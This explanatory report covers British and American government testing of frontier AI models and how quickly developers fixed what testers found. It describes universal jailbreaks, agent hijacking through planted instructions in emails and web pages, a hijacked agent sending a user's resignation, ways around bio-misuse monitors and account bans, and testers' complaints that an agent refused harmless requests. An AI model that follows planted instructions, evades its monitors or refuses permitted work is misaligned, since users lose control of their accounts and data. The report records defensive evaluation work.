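# Government testing of frontier AI models: the vulnerabilities found, how fast developers fixed them, and whether industry expectations changed

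## How governments came to test AI models before release

In government testing of frontier AI models, state researchers examine the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their safeguards, often before the public can use them. In Britain, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does this testing. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it. CAISI is a small centre in the Commerce Department and took a new name in autumn 2026. Both bodies work by voluntary agreement with frontier developers, the companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The testers can look for weaknesses and report them, but fixing them and releasing the model are up to the developer.

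### The safeguards on a deployed model

A large language model learns things from its training text that could help someone break into a computer or make a poison. Developers can filter out some of this knowledge, but students and security engineers need much of the same chemistry and code. So developers leave most of it in and add safeguards.

In the later stages of training, the developer teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, a safeguard called refusal training. Separate, smaller AI systems called classifiers check a user's request or the model's answer and block what they classify as harmful. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) reported that when Anthropic gave its Claude model the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, the company pointed to new classifiers for detecting misuse. In monitoring, which is slower, staff and automated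 tools review past traffic for patterns that no single exchange would reveal, such as one account asking for the same forbidden thing in forty different ways. The developer can then ban the account. It can also restrict access from the start by offering its riskiest features only to customers it has vetted.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks work for one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests. This makes it far more useful to an attacker, because someone pursuing a serious project, such as building a weapon, mostly needs to ask follow-up questions. Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find such weaknesses before someone hostile does.

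### The founding of the institutes

The British body is the older one. It began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. On 26 October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced a permanent AI Safety Institute to succeed it, according to his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, who was addressing a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). Sunak launched the institute on 2 November, at the end of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on safe AI, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*. He also confirmed a deal that day for the institute to test models before release, according to Landi's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a ‘global hub’,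 Rishi Sunak says* (2023).

In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers asked the institute to test new models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI altogether. They did not want developers "marking their own homework". The announcement also named a partnership with an American counterpart, which had barely been set up.

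That counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), resulted from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has worked on measurement for more than a century and has no power to regulate AI companies. Its first formal agreements with developers, dated 29 August 2024, were separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and work with the company on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, together with its British partner. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation* gives these details but mentions no duty to act on the feedback and no deadline for doing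 so.

The companies welcomed the arrangement in statements collected by Waters in *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected the institute to test Anthropic's models rigorously before wide deployment. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, hoped for "a framework that the rest of the world can build on".

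By then, UK AISI had already tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's account of this and guesses that the testers probably had only shallow access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned something deeper. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for that, but the concern is sound because a tester with little access and little time can easily miss what users later find.

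Both bodies changed their names in 2025. On 14 February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The institute would focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The published aims were narrower than the 2023 remit, which included bias, but Kyle's assurance seems fair for the testing of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

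In June Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The centre's job stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, as it would continue to evaluate models and work through voluntary agreements. It would also be industry's main point of contact in the government for such testing (NIST, 2025).

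By 12 October 2026 the centre had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The change is consistent with a late September executive order that directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as described in TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI is the most convenient name for the whole history because nearly all the documented repairs date from the period when the centre used it.

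### The joint tests of late 2024

The two institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out that each institute had run its own tests in parallel. The tests covered biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. It is not clear how long the testers had. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the time only as "a limited period" and says Anthropic received the findings before the release. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the joint test and mentions a separate assessment by the research organisation METR.

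The results on dangerous skills gave little cause for alarm. The model solved 32.5% of the 40 public cybersecurity challenges CAISI set it, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. UK AISI found that it did somewhat better than its rivals on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, scoring 36% against 29%. In biology it mostly performed well below human experts, but with the right software tools it outperformed them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

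The model's safeguards did badly against jailbreaks, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). When CAISI, then called US AISI, made harmful requests directly, 98% of the answers scored 1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the lowest mark. Under each of four jailbreaks, at least half the answers scored 4 or 5, where 4 meant comprehensive and accurate detail. Three of the four jailbreaks were public attacks that the testers used unchanged or altered slightly. Another language model graded the answers, and CAISI had calibrated it against 50 answers graded by hand.

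UK AISI's results are more informative because they bear on whether vulnerabilities had been fixed. It tested the new version of the model with an attack it had written for the previous version, from June, and left the attack unchanged. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the older model had complied 98.7% of the time on a single attempt, and the new one complied 77.8% of the time. When the attacker was allowed five attempts, the new model complied with 97.8% of the requests. Even the drop on the first attempt may not be a real improvement, since, as the institutes cautioned, an attack tuned to one model tends to work unusually well against that model. Of two other attacks, one worked better on the new version and the other much worse.

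The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on a set of hard but harmless science questions, from 60.6% to 60.1%, whereas some jailbreaks make a model less capable. UK AISI also tested the model on simulated harmful tasks as an agent, a system that takes actions with software tools as well as answering questions. A simple attack raised the share of tasks it went along with from 12.9% to 84.4%. The institute concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting harmful answers. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same of other public AI systems.

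These figures describe the protections built into the system the institutes tested. The institutes did not assess measures a developer can take outside that system, such as bans, and they warned that their results could not determine the overall risk. The caveat is fair, but someone who needs five attempts at a question leaves little evidence for a monitoring team to notice.

NIST's summary does not mention any repair or retest, or indicate whether Anthropic changed anything between hearing the findings and releasing the model. The safeguards chapter of the technical report does not give the date Anthropic first learned of the attack written for the June version, so it can't be used to calculate a time to fix. The chapter does show that a weakness UK AISI had found in one version was still more or less present in its successor.

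The second joint test was of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. The institutes published their results on 18 December. As before, they had a "limited period" of access and told the developer before publishing. This time they tested cyber skills, biology, and software and AI development, but not safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* credits experts from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping on the American side. On the same 40 cyber challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the next best model tested. It solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. Otherwise it performed about as well as the models already on the market.

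The o1 test version had trouble using software tools, and the institutes had to adapt their setup so that it could recover from errors. A better-tuned version might have scored higher. The two published accounts also disagree on o1's success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks. NIST's summary gives 36%, which would place o1 behind the best comparison model, while the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives 46%, which would tie it with that model. The summary a month earlier gave 36% as Sonnet's score, so a copying error is possible. No fix is on record, and it is hard to see what would have needed fixing.

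### Which findings a developer can fix

The two tests contrast because the testers were looking for different things. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as how many break-in exercises it solves or how well it reads a protein sequence, while a safeguard test measures how hard it is to get forbidden help out of the model. A third kind of test, which neither joint exercise of 2024 included, examines how a model behaves when it works unsupervised and whether it keeps to the task and limits it was given. UK AISI's remit included the most extreme version of that risk, loss of control, from the beginning. Ten days after the institute changed its name, a ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), repeated that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people using them.

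A capability finding is a measurement of what a model can do, and it usually doesn't involve a defect. When o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved, OpenAI had no bug to fix, and the same skill is useful to people who defend computer systems. A developer worried by such a result can strengthen the safeguards, limit access or hold the model back, but the capability remains.

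Safeguard weaknesses are the findings that developers can most naturally fix, but the fixes vary widely. Some weaknesses are ordinary software flaws in the product around the model, which a patch fixes permanently. Jailbreaks are harder to fix. The developer can block the particular wording a tester used, which is quick but may do little against a variant. Or it can retrain a classifier or the model to stop the whole family of attacks, which takes longer and may also make the system refuse innocent requests. The value of a partial fix is hard to judge because, as the Sonnet figures show, a safeguard that stops one attempt in five gives little protection against a person who can try again.

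Behavioural findings are probably the hardest to resolve. If an agent oversteps its limits in a small share of runs, the cause lies somewhere in its training, not in a single line of code. The developer can train against the behaviour or restrict the agent so that overstepping does less damage. Showing that the behaviour has gone is difficult, since a clean set of results may only mean that there were too few runs or that the test was too easy to recognise.

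### From access to publication

Getting from a tester's first login to a published result takes eight steps: access, attack, report, triage, repair, retest, release decision and publication. The steps can overlap or repeat, and several often leave no public record.

Testers need different access for different tests. To measure capability, they want a helpful-only model, one without refusal training, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Developers "frequently provide" CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the May 2026 announcement of agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. To test safeguards, they need a model with the protections users will encounter, and preferably some knowledge of how those protections work. The version of o1 that the institutes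 received in 2024 lacked some of the mitigations planned for the public version, so testers would have learned little about the finished product by attacking its safeguards. Testers seem to have gained deeper access since then. In *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

In the 2024 tests, staff first ran a small development set of tasks to find and correct faults in their own setup before the full run. Testing time was limited, as it is before every release. The institutes warned that users would find further ways around the safeguards, so a test that finds no jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists, especially if the test was short.

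The testers then report to the developer, and the time to fix runs from that report until the repair is in force. The developer triages the finding, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to deal with first. These judgments can reasonably differ, because companies set different limits on acceptable use, and the institutes conceded in 2024 that what counts as a harmful request is often subjective.

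After a developer repairs a vulnerability, someone outside the company should attack the system again to check the developer's claim that the repair worked. Much of the public record has little detail about this retesting. In September 2025, for example, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" at both companies. It is useful that a government body confirmed its tests led to improvements, but NIST referred readers to the companies' own blog posts for what those improvements were.

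The developer alone decides whether to release a model. The institutes said in both of their 2024 technical reports that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe or appropriate to release. Press coverage does not always reflect this. Campus Technology reported that Anthropic had carried out the testing with the two institutes "to ensure" that Claude 3.5 Sonnet met the company's own safety standard, which suggests a stronger assurance than the institutes had given.

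Publication is the last step, and it does not always happen. The Sonnet results appeared 28 days after the model's release and the o1 results 13 days after, both too late to help anyone decide whether to start using the model. The institutes gave the attacks code names instead of describing them, so that the report could not be used as instructions, and UK AISI did not publish its biology findings. By November 2026 the US centre had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026).

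## ChatGPT Agent, July 2025: two security flaws fixed within one business day

The best-known claim about how quickly a developer fixed a flaw found by government testers concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released on 17 July 2025 to carry out tasks on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists its tools as a web browser on a remote computer, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside accounts such as Google Drive. A user can log the agent in to a website and let it work there. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore do far more damage than one who gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot.

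### What CAISI found

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. In some circumstances, they could have let a skilled attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. Nearly everything public about the flaws comes from OpenAI's post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (12 September 2025). OpenAI wrote that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that it fixed the flaws within one business day.

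The two flaws came to light after ChatGPT Agent was released to the public, so pre-deployment testing had not caught them. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand the system's architecture, but according to OpenAI the flaws were found later, during the team's "ongoing probing" of the released system. Several cybersecurity organisations that OpenAI brought in during development to attack the system with planted instructions had also missed them.

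CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections in OpenAI's design. After further analysis, it bypassed those protections by combining the flaws, which were of a kind found in ordinary software, with a weakness specific to AI agents, which sometimes obey instructions that an outsider has planted in the material they read. The complete attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the initial belief that the flaws were harmless to OpenAI's engineers, but the article relies on OpenAI's post, which attributes that belief to CAISI.

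The mistaken first impression is probably the most instructive part of the case. A conventional security review that assessed each software flaw separately could have rated both as minor, and a team that studied only the model might have noticed that outsiders could mislead it without seeing what an attacker could achieve by doing so. OpenAI credited CAISI's mix of cybersecurity and machine-learning expertise, which seems fair.

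OpenAI did not explain what the 50% was a percentage of. If it was the share of attempts that succeeded, an attacker targeting one person would have had a roughly even chance on each try. An attacker who could set the same trap for thousands of users could have succeeded against many of them despite the failures.

### Agent hijacking, and how CAISI had measured it

CAISI had published work on agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, six months before ChatGPT Agent came out. In this attack, someone puts instructions into an email, a file or a web page, and an agent that reads them while doing another task for its user carries them out. This can happen because the language model inside the agent usually receives the developer's instructions and the outside data as one combined input, with no firm boundary between what it should obey and what it should only read.

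CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from January 2025, describes experiments with AgentDojo, an open-source test framework that researchers at ETH Zurich built. AgentDojo simulates four settings where people might use an agent: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent has a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack that tries to divert it to a malicious task. The hijacking succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

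CAISI tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the two institutes had jointly examined before its release. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded only 11% of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on held-out office tasks, so that an attack could not score well merely by fitting the examples used to design it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although nobody had tuned them for those settings. The earlier 11% rate evidently reflected the age of the attacks more than the strength of the model.

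CAISI also added three kinds of malicious task that the framework lacked: downloading and running an untrusted program, sending a user's files in bulk to a stranger, and emailing a personalised phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet that day. CAISI frequently got the agent to follow all three kinds of instruction. The first is close to what the flaws in ChatGPT Agent later allowed, since a person who can run any program on a computer more or less controls it.

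Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57%, but it varied widely by task. The agent often ran the malicious program, but seldom completed an elaborate task that involved stealing files and then demanding a ransom. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 tries would almost always have been enough, so in some cases the attack must have failed nearly every time.

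### Why one day could be enough

CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of security risk in AI agents, which helps to explain the quick repair. An agent consists of at least one AI model and the "scaffolding" software that gives the model its tools. Some of its risks are the same as in any other software, such as faults in how a system checks who is logging in, while others come from the model. OpenAI called the two flaws "traditional cyber vulnerabilities", which puts them in the first group, and the hijacking belongs in the second.

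The code and settings for a service like ChatGPT Agent sit largely on the company's own servers, so an engineer who has located a fault can change the code, test it and release it to every user at once. Changing a model's behaviour, by contrast, requires further training and new checks, because that behaviour depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training.

CAISI's attack needed both the software flaws and the hijacking, so fixing the software flaws would have been enough to stop it. OpenAI probably did this, but it did not say what it changed. It could also have updated its automated monitors and filters, which the system card says it can do rapidly when it learns of a new attack, but a new filter might have missed a variant of CAISI's attack.

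Neither remedy would have made the model itself harder to mislead. OpenAI's own tests at release, which covered the model without the surrounding protections, had shown uneven results. In the visual browser, the model ignored irrelevant instructions in 95% of the cases drawn from earlier red-teaming. It resisted 67% of attacks that tried to make it find sensitive data and send it out, compared with 75% for one version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browsing agent. OpenAI partly made up for this with limits on the product. The agent was supposed to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and it paused on sensitive sites if the user stopped watching. OpenAI had also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that an attacker could not steal data from it.

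In December 2025, OpenAI repaired the model behind ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a similar agent built in, after automated red-teaming at the company found a new class of hijacking attacks. In one demonstration, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trained a new version of the model against such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it, and rolled both out to users. OpenAI did not state the time between discovery and repair.

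### How well the one-day figure stands up

The one-business-day figure comes only from OpenAI. NIST's September 2025 statement crediting CAISI's work with security improvements gives neither the number of flaws nor the repair time. CAISI did refer readers to OpenAI's post, which it presumably would not have done if it had thought the post seriously wrong. That gives the figure some support but is far from confirmation.

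The one-business-day figure is at least believable. Private firms have reported that other flaws in OpenAI's agents took from four days, in a case Townsend covered for SecurityWeek, to as much as two weeks, in a case from the security company Aurascape (2025), to fix.

The one-business-day figure is also imprecise. OpenAI gave no date for the report or the repair, and one business day can last from Friday to Monday. OpenAI seems to have counted from when CAISI reported a working attack. CAISI had already known about the underlying flaws for some time but had thought them harmless. OpenAI did not say how long CAISI had known or whether it had mentioned the flaws earlier. The figure doesn't measure how long anyone who found the flaws could have exploited them. OpenAI dated the collaboration to July, so if the repair also came in July, the released product was exposed for two weeks at most.

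Neither OpenAI nor CAISI has described a retest. CAISI may well have rerun its attack, since it had already built it, but no result is public. In the same post, OpenAI reported UK AISI's view that the safeguards against biological misuse, which UK AISI was testing in the same product, had become substantially stronger. OpenAI reported no such judgement from CAISI on the repaired agent.

It is also unknown whether anyone exploited the flaws before CAISI found them, and OpenAI does not address this in its post. Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) that it had not yet seen "significant adoption of this technique by attackers". This is mildly reassuring, but it concerns prompt injection in general and does not rule out a few unnoticed attacks.

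A fuller account from CAISI may never appear, because officials have reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its test findings. US Senator Ted Budd responded to those reports in June 2026 with a letter asking the White House to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### Prompt injection since the repair

OpenAI continued to describe agent hijacking as an unsolved problem after the July 2025 fix. In October its chief information security officer called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem", in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. In December the company wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning, according to Techzine.

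The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison with scams. It argued that scams exploit human inattention and trust, while prompt injection exploits a technical defect in language models, which cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's. The objection seems right about the cause, and it leaves open the possibility that a differently built system would not have the defect. But both views imply that some attacks will succeed against the agents people use today.

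OpenAI has increasingly designed its products on that assumption. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that filters usually miss well-developed attacks because detecting one can be as hard as detecting a lie. The company therefore also tries to limit what a misled agent can do. If an agent is about to send a third party something it learned in a conversation, the system either shows the user the information and asks for permission, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI called its approach effective but published no success rates. This defence is ordinary software, so OpenAI can patch it quickly, but it can also contain software flaws like the ones CAISI found.

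Outside researchers have kept finding such problems. In September 2025 OpenAI patched a flaw in its Deep Research agent that could have exposed users' Gmail data, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025). The security firm Radware, which had found that flaw, then found several more ways to abuse ChatGPT's connections to email and other services, and OpenAI fixed those on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* covers a third case, in November 2026, when OpenAI patched ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode after researchers got around it and reached a user's entire chat history.

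Other developers' agents have the same problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by UK AISI and several developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent did the harmful thing and gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

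These rates are much lower than the 81% of January 2025, but they include every failed experiment made while developing an attack, whereas the 81% describes a finished attack. Participants also kept succeeding at a roughly steady rate throughout the competition, so they did not seem to be running out of ideas. However, they could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

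CAISI helped design the analysis, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Both government institutes received the full set of attacks, and each participating developer received those against its own models. Gray Swan has run new rounds of the competition up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

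## OpenAI's biological safeguards, May to August 2025: repeated rounds of attack and repair

In the same summer that CAISI found its two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, UK AISI was attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using the product to make biological weapons. The work began in May 2025, before the agent came out, and continued through the release of GPT-5, OpenAI's next main model, on 7 August. Nearly everything public about this work comes from OpenAI, which described it in the system cards for the two products and again in September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

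### The safeguards UK AISI attacked

In June 2025 OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, which it defines as being able to meaningfully help someone with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) said the company would not release such a model until it was confident that it had sufficiently reduced the risk. ChatGPT Agent was the first product it treated as High, followed by the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that either had reached that level and described the classification as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business*, an outside assessment of the agent's biosecurity measures, recommended the same caution to other developers.

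OpenAI trained both models to refuse any help with weapons and to avoid giving detailed practical advice on biology that could be used for either medicine or an attack. A fast classifier picked out text about biology and passed it to a slower monitor, a reasoning model that determined whether the text was too dangerous to show the user. OpenAI also used software and human reviewers to find and ban users who kept seeking dangerous help.

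In OpenAI's published tests, the classifier recognised 96% of biology-related material. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of its alarms were false. But OpenAI reckoned that an attacker would have to question a model persistently for weeks or months to cause serious harm. If the misses happened at random, someone who needed ten dangerous answers would almost certainly set off the monitor at least once. Universal jailbreaks remove that protection, so UK AISI looked for them.

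### The access and the cycle of repairs

OpenAI gave UK AISI much more access than ordinary users have. The testers received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. They could also read the monitor's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before reaching a verdict, so they could presumably see why an attack had failed. OpenAI switched off selected protections so the team could test one part of the system at a time, and disabled the bans that would have locked the testers out.

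UK AISI's team combined red-teamers with biosecurity specialists. OpenAI had explained in June that this kind of testing needs both, because most red-teamers cannot judge whether an answer about a pathogen is dangerous, and most biologists have never tried to break a model.

UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. UK AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and UK AISI would attack again, sometimes using a special configuration that OpenAI had built in response to the last results. OpenAI supplied the biological queries for at least some of this work, and its policies defined what counted as misuse. The testing could therefore show whether OpenAI was enforcing its definition of misuse, but not whether that definition was right.

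The early rounds targeted o3, an older reasoning model, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks, which later also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent. Similarly, in 2024 an attack written for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet still worked on the next. This time the testers found the problem before the new product was public, and OpenAI reported on release day that it had patched all seven attacks. The four rounds took place between May and 17 July, so each took less than three weeks on average. OpenAI did not give a time to fix for any single attack.

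OpenAI's timing was worse with GPT-5, which it released before patching a jailbreak it knew about. UK AISI had found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's trained refusals without making its answers any worse. OpenAI's monitor flagged the answers from all but one of these, which got past every layer of safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the day of release, states that this jailbreak "is being patched". OpenAI has not said when it fixed it. ChatGPT Agent used the same monitoring models and had been public for three weeks, so the jailbreak may have worked there as well.

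By September the count had reached more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI sorted the repairs into three kinds:

- Product engineering. In some configurations, dangerous content could go into the system or come out of it without triggering moderation at all. OpenAI changed the configuration of the product to close these gaps.
- Classifier training. UK AISI found a set of universal jailbreaks that worked against the monitoring systems, partly by hand and partly with automated tools. OpenAI used the set to improve the monitors and to measure the improvement.
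- Enforcement of policy. OpenAI gave no example. The phrase probably covers mistakes in how the system applied the company's written rules.

OpenAI did not publish the number of reports in each group. The configuration gaps were probably the easiest to fix permanently, since they resemble ordinary software faults. The classifier repairs are harder to judge because OpenAI did not mention holding back any jailbreaks for testing. If it tested its monitors on the same jailbreaks it had used to improve them, a good score would be weak evidence that they could catch new ones.

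This case is stronger than the one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent because the cycle included retesting. But on 17 July OpenAI still planned to send UK AISI the updated system for further tests, so UK AISI may not have confirmed the final patches before the agent's release.

### Whether the safeguards became stronger

According to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the full system of safeguards substantially stronger by the end of the collaboration. By then, a universal attack on the whole system required sophisticated techniques, and developing one triggered many flags. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious person developing such an attack and that the company would eventually ban them.

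UK AISI confirmed the collaboration and the deep access in a short statement, but gave no findings and referred readers to OpenAI's account. Xander Davies of its red team partly confirmed that account in December. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) said his team had found attacks on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, reported them and worked with OpenAI on fixes. He also said his team took about five hours to break one unnamed model's safeguards against biological misuse, and about ten minutes to break its safeguards against other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to developers' targeted investment in a narrow set of requests. That fits OpenAI's account, though his team had still broken every model it had tried.

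The argument about bans is plausible, and OpenAI has some evidence for it. It ran two days of red-teamers' traffic on ChatGPT Agent through its normal enforcement process. Every red-teamer active on those days went into the queue for human review, and staff banned them all. In a separate exercise on GPT-5, the system blocked people trying to jailbreak it about once every four messages.

However, UK AISI worked with the bans switched off. The claim that a ban would have stopped an attacker before they finished a universal jailbreak is therefore inferred from the number of flags, not observed. An attacker can also avoid a ban by spreading the work over several accounts, a risk that OpenAI itself listed and said it had measures against. A finished jailbreak can also be passed to someone whose account has no history of flags.

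Bans are weaker still in the API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. GPT-5 was the first High model OpenAI offered there. OpenAI may not be able to tell whether a harmful request came from the company that holds the account or from one of that company's customers. It introduced a label that companies can attach to each customer's requests, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off everyone else. It planned to recommend the label after repeated harmful requests and possibly revoke access if a company declined to use it.

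### What the special access does to the results

Unlike real attackers, UK AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and turn off the bans. OpenAI pointed out that this access let UK AISI find some failures that a malicious user would have much more trouble reaching. An ordinary attacker would probably have found less in the same three months than UK AISI described in its dozen or so reports.

But three months is short, and a popular product attracts many people who can keep trying to break it for as long as it is on the market. Reading the monitor's reasoning helps a small team make up for some of the difference in people and time. Internal documents can also leak, and a defence that fails once outsiders learn how it works is unreliable.

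Turning off individual protections also helps testers find weaknesses in one layer that another can hide. Testers who see only the finished product might never learn how weak the underlying model is. FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tested ChatGPT Agent, warned that the agent's defences relied heavily on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure.

On balance, the access seems well worth giving. The reports gave OpenAI a good list of things to fix, but they are much less useful for estimating how much danger the public was in.

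### What private testers found in the same products

OpenAI also hired or invited many private testers. The table lists their biological findings alongside UK AISI's, as OpenAI reported them in the two system cards.

| Testers | Product | Effort | Findings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | ChatGPT Agent | Four rounds from May | 7 universal attacks | OpenAI patched all seven |
| 16 people with biosafety-related PhDs | ChatGPT Agent | Not published | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds | OpenAI patched each of the 16 or judged the content acceptable before release |
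| FAR.AI | ChatGPT Agent | 40 hours over two weeks | 3 partial vulnerabilities | None got past every layer |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | Not published | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which evaded every layer | Repair unfinished at release |
| 19 people with biology PhDs | GPT-5 (API) | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 of them with information of practical use for weapons | The monitor would have blocked those three |
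| FAR.AI | GPT-5 (API) | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible route past the monitoring, with much worse answers | OpenAI was working on some of them and planned more repairs after release |
| Participants on Gray Swan's platform | GPT-5 | 28,367 attempts | 277 good-quality reports, in six families | Of 60 examples checked, the monitor would have blocked 58, and the other two were grading errors |

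Private testers sent in many more reports, but the numbers are not comparable, because a private tester could submit a single conversation, which is much less significant than a universal attack, and 25 of the 179 submissions on ChatGPT Agent were complaints that it had refused something harmless. Getting past every layer is a better measure. By that measure, UK AISI and FAR.AI account for all the serious findings on GPT-5, and UK AISI's seven universal attacks are the most serious on ChatGPT Agent. CAISI also tested the biological safeguards of both products, but OpenAI has published no weakness that CAISI found.

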